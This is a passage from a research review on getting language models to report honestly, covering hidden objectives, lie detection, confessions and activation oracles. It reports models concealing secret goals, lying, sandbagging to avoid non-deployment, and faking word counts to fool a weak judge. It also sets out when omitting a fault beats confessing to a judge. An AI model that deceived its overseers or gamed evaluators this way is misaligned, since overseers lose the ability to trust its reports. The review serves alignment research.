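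The tests were four tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, that had little in common with school questions. In each, the model did a job for a user while pursuing a second objective that its system prompt told it to keep secret. In one, it organised a day trip and also had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In another, it worked as a tutor and had to get the user to reveal an email address. Control runs had no hidden objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had one.

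They scored the answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of admissions that are correct and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 never admitted anything and scored 0. With it, the average was 0.98, and the model falsely admitted a hidden objective in at most 1 per cent of control cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the objectives' details, depending on the task, compared with none before. In three of the four tasks, this share did not change when the system prompt also supplied an innocent decoy objective for the model to cite. The fine-tuning affected only the reports. The model still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before.

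Before Li and colleagues trained it, GPT-4.1 already judged correctly whether its earlier answer was true 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers wrote the false answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task. When they trained it only to make mistakes, its accuracy at judging its answers dropped to 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that training on the false answer makes the model less honest about its errors, so training on the admission has something to correct and changes the model more. On this account, training made an existing habit of honest reporting apply more widely.

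Another variation separates labels that match the model's beliefs from labels that match the facts. The researchers collected very difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. In one dataset, the assistant admitted errors according to the facts, so it called its preferred answer false. In the other, it called that answer true and the correct one false. Training on the facts mostly stopped the model from disclosing hidden objectives, while training on its beliefs restored much of that disclosure. Correct labels can therefore fail to teach honesty if the model believes they are wrong. This supports Christiano's advice to leave out labels that the model can find fault with, although he was concerned about mistaken labels and these were accurate.

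The fine-tuned model also became less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it, doing so 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. Revealing a hidden objective breaks an instruction in the system prompt, so some of the disclosures may come from disobedience. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. The model also rarely made false admissions, so it was not simply saying yes to any suspicious question.

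A model imitating the user, who couldn't see the system prompt, would have reported no hidden objective, so the result is evidence against imitation of an uninformed person. The model could still have been imitating someone who had read the entire transcript, where the objective was written in plain English. When the fine-tuned model answered questions about transcripts produced by the ordinary GPT-4.1, it detected hidden objectives almost as well but revealed fewer details, and the decoys became effective.

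### Models that conceal what they know

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares many ways of making models honest. The researchers define a lie as any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it is meant to deceive. They allowed no labels or examples that required understanding the test questions, because developers would have none in the cases that matter most. The tests used versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7, except for the hidden-goal test, which used Claude Haiku 3.5.

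| Test | What the model does | Evidence that it has the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Answers a multiple-choice question wrongly when the user seems to plan harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| MASK | States a falsehood that suits its role, such as campaign worker | It answers correctly without the pressure |
| Password Lock | Fails at mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them when the password is there |
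| Secret Side Constraint | Denies following an instruction written in a simple cipher | It follows the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Denies that it exploits the biases of reward models | Some unusual prompts bring out statements about the goal |

The most effective training method used about 10,000 system prompts that tell an assistant to deceive people, for example by playing down a driver's brake problems. In some training conversations, the user asks whether the assistant has deceptive instructions. In others, the user asks whether the advice it just gave was honest. The assistant tells the truth each time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote these replies itself under an extra instruction to be honest.

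This training raised the average share of honest answers across the five tests from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as computer code or web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement did not come only from the models losing the ability to lie.

With both measures, honesty reached about 80 per cent or more on Harm Pressure, MASK and the cipher. The password-locked model recovered 58 per cent of its unlocked performance. On the hidden goal, honesty training reached only 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for prompting alone. Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate mode in which the model would always be honest. The model still sometimes lied in that mode, and the training also made it more honest in its ordinary mode.

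The cipher test is the closest to ELK. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell that the denial is false, so a model that predicted this overseer's opinion would keep denying. After training, the model often decoded the instruction and reported it. But whoever wrote the training replies could read everything in the prompt, and a model that learned to predict such a writer would also report whatever it could read there. Honesty training worked least well on the hidden goal, which is stored in the model's weights rather than its prompt. However, the model in that test was also smaller, and Wang and colleagues are unsure how much it knows about its own goal.

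They have similar doubts about the password-locked model. The definition of a lie requires a belief, but because the model gets the mathematics wrong in most contexts, it might believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief. When the researchers had it continue a conversation by writing the user's next message, the imagined user rejected 77 per cent of its wrong solutions but also 40 per cent of its correct ones, so the evidence for a belief is mixed.

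Models trained to lie could often still recognise their lies. Wang and colleagues showed the models their own statements in a new conversation and asked them to rate how likely each was to contain a falsehood. The chance that a random lie got a higher rating than a random honest statement averaged 0.82, and honesty training with a prompt raised it to 0.88. The models had learned to give particular false answers but not to defend them in every context. The researchers had made little effort to build a model that lies consistently, which would be a harder test.

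### A reward for confessing

In these two studies, people or other models wrote the honest replies in advance. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) instead describes rewarding a model for a confession that it writes after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats in its answer keeps that reward and can get more by admitting that it cheated.

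OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on datasets designed to provoke it to cheat, disobey instructions, invent facts or scheme. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all answers, not just the bad ones, so if the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for instance, it would have concealed or missed 22 per cent of its misbehaviour.

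The judge has no list of correct verdicts, so the method depends on what the judge can be persuaded to accept. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the method works if honesty is "the path of least resistance", the easiest way to raise the expected reward. Their example is a programming task where the model has a 10 per cent chance of finding a real solution and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests. Cheating therefore has the higher expected reward for the answer. But in the confession, the model can show how it cheated. Even if the judge would believe a false denial half the time, admitting the truth earns more as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

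If the judge either accepts or rejects a confession, and acceptance earns a fixed reward, the condition is

a > b

where a is the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission and b is the probability that it accepts a confession that leaves the fault out. Barak and colleagues expect a to be high for deliberate misbehaviour, because the model can supply evidence and the judge has only one claim to check.

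One experiment tested this with a weak judge. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting wrong lengths. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

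The model's confessions therefore differed from what the judge would have concluded from the answer alone, which makes this stronger evidence than a test with a reliable labeller. But the reward depends on what the judge thinks after reading the confession, and the judge can check a sentence once the confession points to it. On this task, a model that predicted the judge's reaction would admit the wrong counts, just as an honest model would.

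They separate when a fault is hard to notice and hard to explain. The following probabilities are invented.

| Fault | Judge accepts an admission, a | Judge accepts an omission, b | What earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word counts | 0.98 | 0.50 | Admitting |
| Subtle sabotage | 0.95 | 0.999 | Omitting |
| An equal mixture, when the model can't tell which faults the judge will miss | 0.965 | 0.75 | Admitting |

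The last row gives some reason for optimism about current models. A model that can't predict which omissions will succeed does best by admitting everything, but once it can predict them, it does best by admitting only the faults in the first row. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes implies the same for any evaluator whose errors a capable model can predict.

A heavy penalty for omissions would help only when the judge finds them. In the second row, the judge notices one omission in a thousand, so the penalty must be more than 49 times the reward for an accepted confession. Developers could also give the judge more computing time, but it might still not understand what the model did. Developers can therefore most easily make confessing the easiest way to earn reward when the judge can recognise a fault once someone points it out. ELK is largely about faults that the judge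 can't recognise even then.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model already made few false admissions. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail to follow an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. This is evidence that training increased the model's existing willingness to report.

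Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the failed confessions, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases. A judge can check a wrong answer far more easily than the motive for it, so this is roughly what one would expect if the reward taught the model to report what the judge can verify. The posts don't test that explanation against others.

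In most of the other missed confessions, the model had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or not noticed its mistake, so its confession was honest but untrue. Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession's fixed format may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. A written chain of reasoning can reveal such problems, and in many of their comparisons a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that read the confession.

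### Asking for an ideal evaluator

The accuracy of a confession's reward depends on the judge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use flawed evaluators by describing them to the model, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

In the arithmetic experiment, this usually made the model agree with fewer wrong sums. The researchers also ran an experiment on political bias. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts on opposing political positions and had a model answer them from four editorial viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the biased answers, with a description of the viewpoint in each prompt. In the test, they replaced this with a description of an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training.

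A separate language model judged whether the answers treated both sides evenly. After training with descriptions, they did in 64.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent after the same training without descriptions and 49.4 per cent with randomly assigned ones. The original Llama, given the same request for an unbiased answer, scored 82.0 per cent, though it refused to answer much more often. The descriptions recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that the biased data had removed. The researchers treat the result as only an indication, because the judge came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training answers.

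For ELK, the ideal evaluator would know everything the model knows, including what happened behind a screen in the vault. No real evaluator can label examples in that way. The training data might contain a hurried evaluator, a careful one and a careful one with AI assistance, and a trick that fools all three gets the same wrong label from each. Two rules fit these data equally well:

- Answer as the described evaluator would if the description were true.
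- Predict the label that the developers' actual procedure produces when it attaches that description.

The rules differ only for descriptions that the developers can't implement. The first rule yields the truth when the description is of the ideal evaluator. Under the second, the model has to guess which real procedure is behind an implausible description, and the most likely answer may be the most careful procedure it has seen. Contest entries that numbered their evaluators from careless to careful had the same problem.

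*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges this objection. It replies that a model will take a description seriously at least where it is otherwise uncertain about the evaluator, and that developers can more easily describe their feedback accurately than make it perfect. These points make it plausible that the method is an improvement, but they don't favour the first rule over the second when the model knows that no such evaluator exists. The researchers say they are uncertain about this failure.

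Their experiments required less extrapolation than ELK would. In the political experiment, an unbiased viewpoint lies between the progressive and conservative ones used in training. In the arithmetic experiment, the evaluator used after training was less suggestible than any in training, but rejecting a wrong sum had already earned more reward than accepting it over half of the training range. The model only had to keep doing what worked for the least suggestible evaluators from training. An experiment closer to ELK would include mistakes that every evaluator in training makes, and test whether describing an ideal evaluator removes them.

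### A reporter that reads another model's activations

In all these methods, the model reports on itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate reporter to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. This reporter is the nearest equivalent in current language models to the one in the SmartVault.

An activation oracle begins as a copy of the model it will read. The researchers run the subject model on some text and collect activation vectors from one of its layers. They then put placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?". At an early layer of the oracle, they change the activation h at each placeholder to

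h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the vector from the subject and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so the oracle can take vectors of different sizes from different layers.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions in the subject's system prompt, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) just before or after the passage that produced the activations. The subject was always an ordinary model without planted secrets.

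The answer in each of these tasks depends on text that someone could read. An oracle could therefore learn to reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as a reader would, which earlier researchers had called text inversion. Such an oracle would be much like a human simulator. Testing whether an oracle does more requires questions about something that isn't in the text.

One group of subjects had learned to play the word game Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, while the best earlier method for interpreting model internals did so 4 per cent of the time. Other subjects followed encoded instructions and concealed them. The oracle scored 59 per cent on these, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. In a third test, subjects had learned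 invented facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to report details such as a favourite food when given only a name. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These scores show that oracles can read some information that a person could not get from the text. The 14 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the subjects' knowledge was unreliable. They answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the fictional people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The oracle may have missed facts that the activations contained, or the activations may not have contained those facts at that point.

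Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's activations contain information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. A wrong guess can therefore look the same as a correct reading to someone who doesn't already know the right answer.

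Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether an oracle does better when it is trained on the model being questioned. They used new Taboo players based on Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one oracle on the original model and others on models with particular secret words, then asked each oracle to name the words. The clearest results came from players that were trained only on the game and gave helpful hints.

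| Oracle's training activations | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The differences were smaller for subjects that had learned to refuse questions about the word, but training on the same secret did not reliably help in any case. Simple probes could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the information was present in the oracle but did not make it into its answer. This is probably because traces of the word were present throughout training while the questions were about other things, so the oracle could ignore the word without any increase in loss.

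This bears on whether honest reporting was the easier thing to learn. The oracle received the secret in a form it could decode, but training still favoured answers that left it out, because no label required it. In the vault, the reporter would likewise train on a predictor that already contains information its labellers never mention. An oracle trained on an earlier or simpler version of the predictor might avoid this problem, but it would have to handle any concepts the predictor had learned since.

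### Planted secrets

The researchers could score all these reports because they knew the right answers, which someone had usually planted. Li and colleagues wrote the hidden objectives into the system prompt, and other researchers had taught the Taboo players their words. Even *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment, studies a model that researchers built for the purpose.

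The secrets planted in these tests are all things people can state. None is a fact for which people have no concept, or one that only a great deal of inference could uncover, so the tests leave out the cases that are hardest for a direct translator. Training a model on one secret can also leave unusually strong traces in its activations. Karvonen and colleagues used Taboo players whose training data were 90 per cent ordinary conversation, which should weaken such traces, but they caution that real training changes a model in many more ways at once.

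Knowing the answers can also help researchers tune their methods. For each secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. In its arithmetic experiment, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* chose which version of a model to keep by testing it with an evaluator less suggestible than any in training. Both are normal experimental practices, but a developer who didn't know the secret or the correct sums couldn't use either.

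After honesty training, the model with the hidden goal sometimes listed specific habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes and giving population figures when nobody needed them. The researchers could compare these with the list of 52 invented biases on which they had trained the model. Without such a list, developers would have to investigate each admission separately. Wang and colleagues think confessions would clearly be useful to developers who can do this, but add that such developers might manage with a simpler method. With honesty prompts alone, at least one of four answers about the hidden goal was honest about as often as a single answer from their best-trained model.
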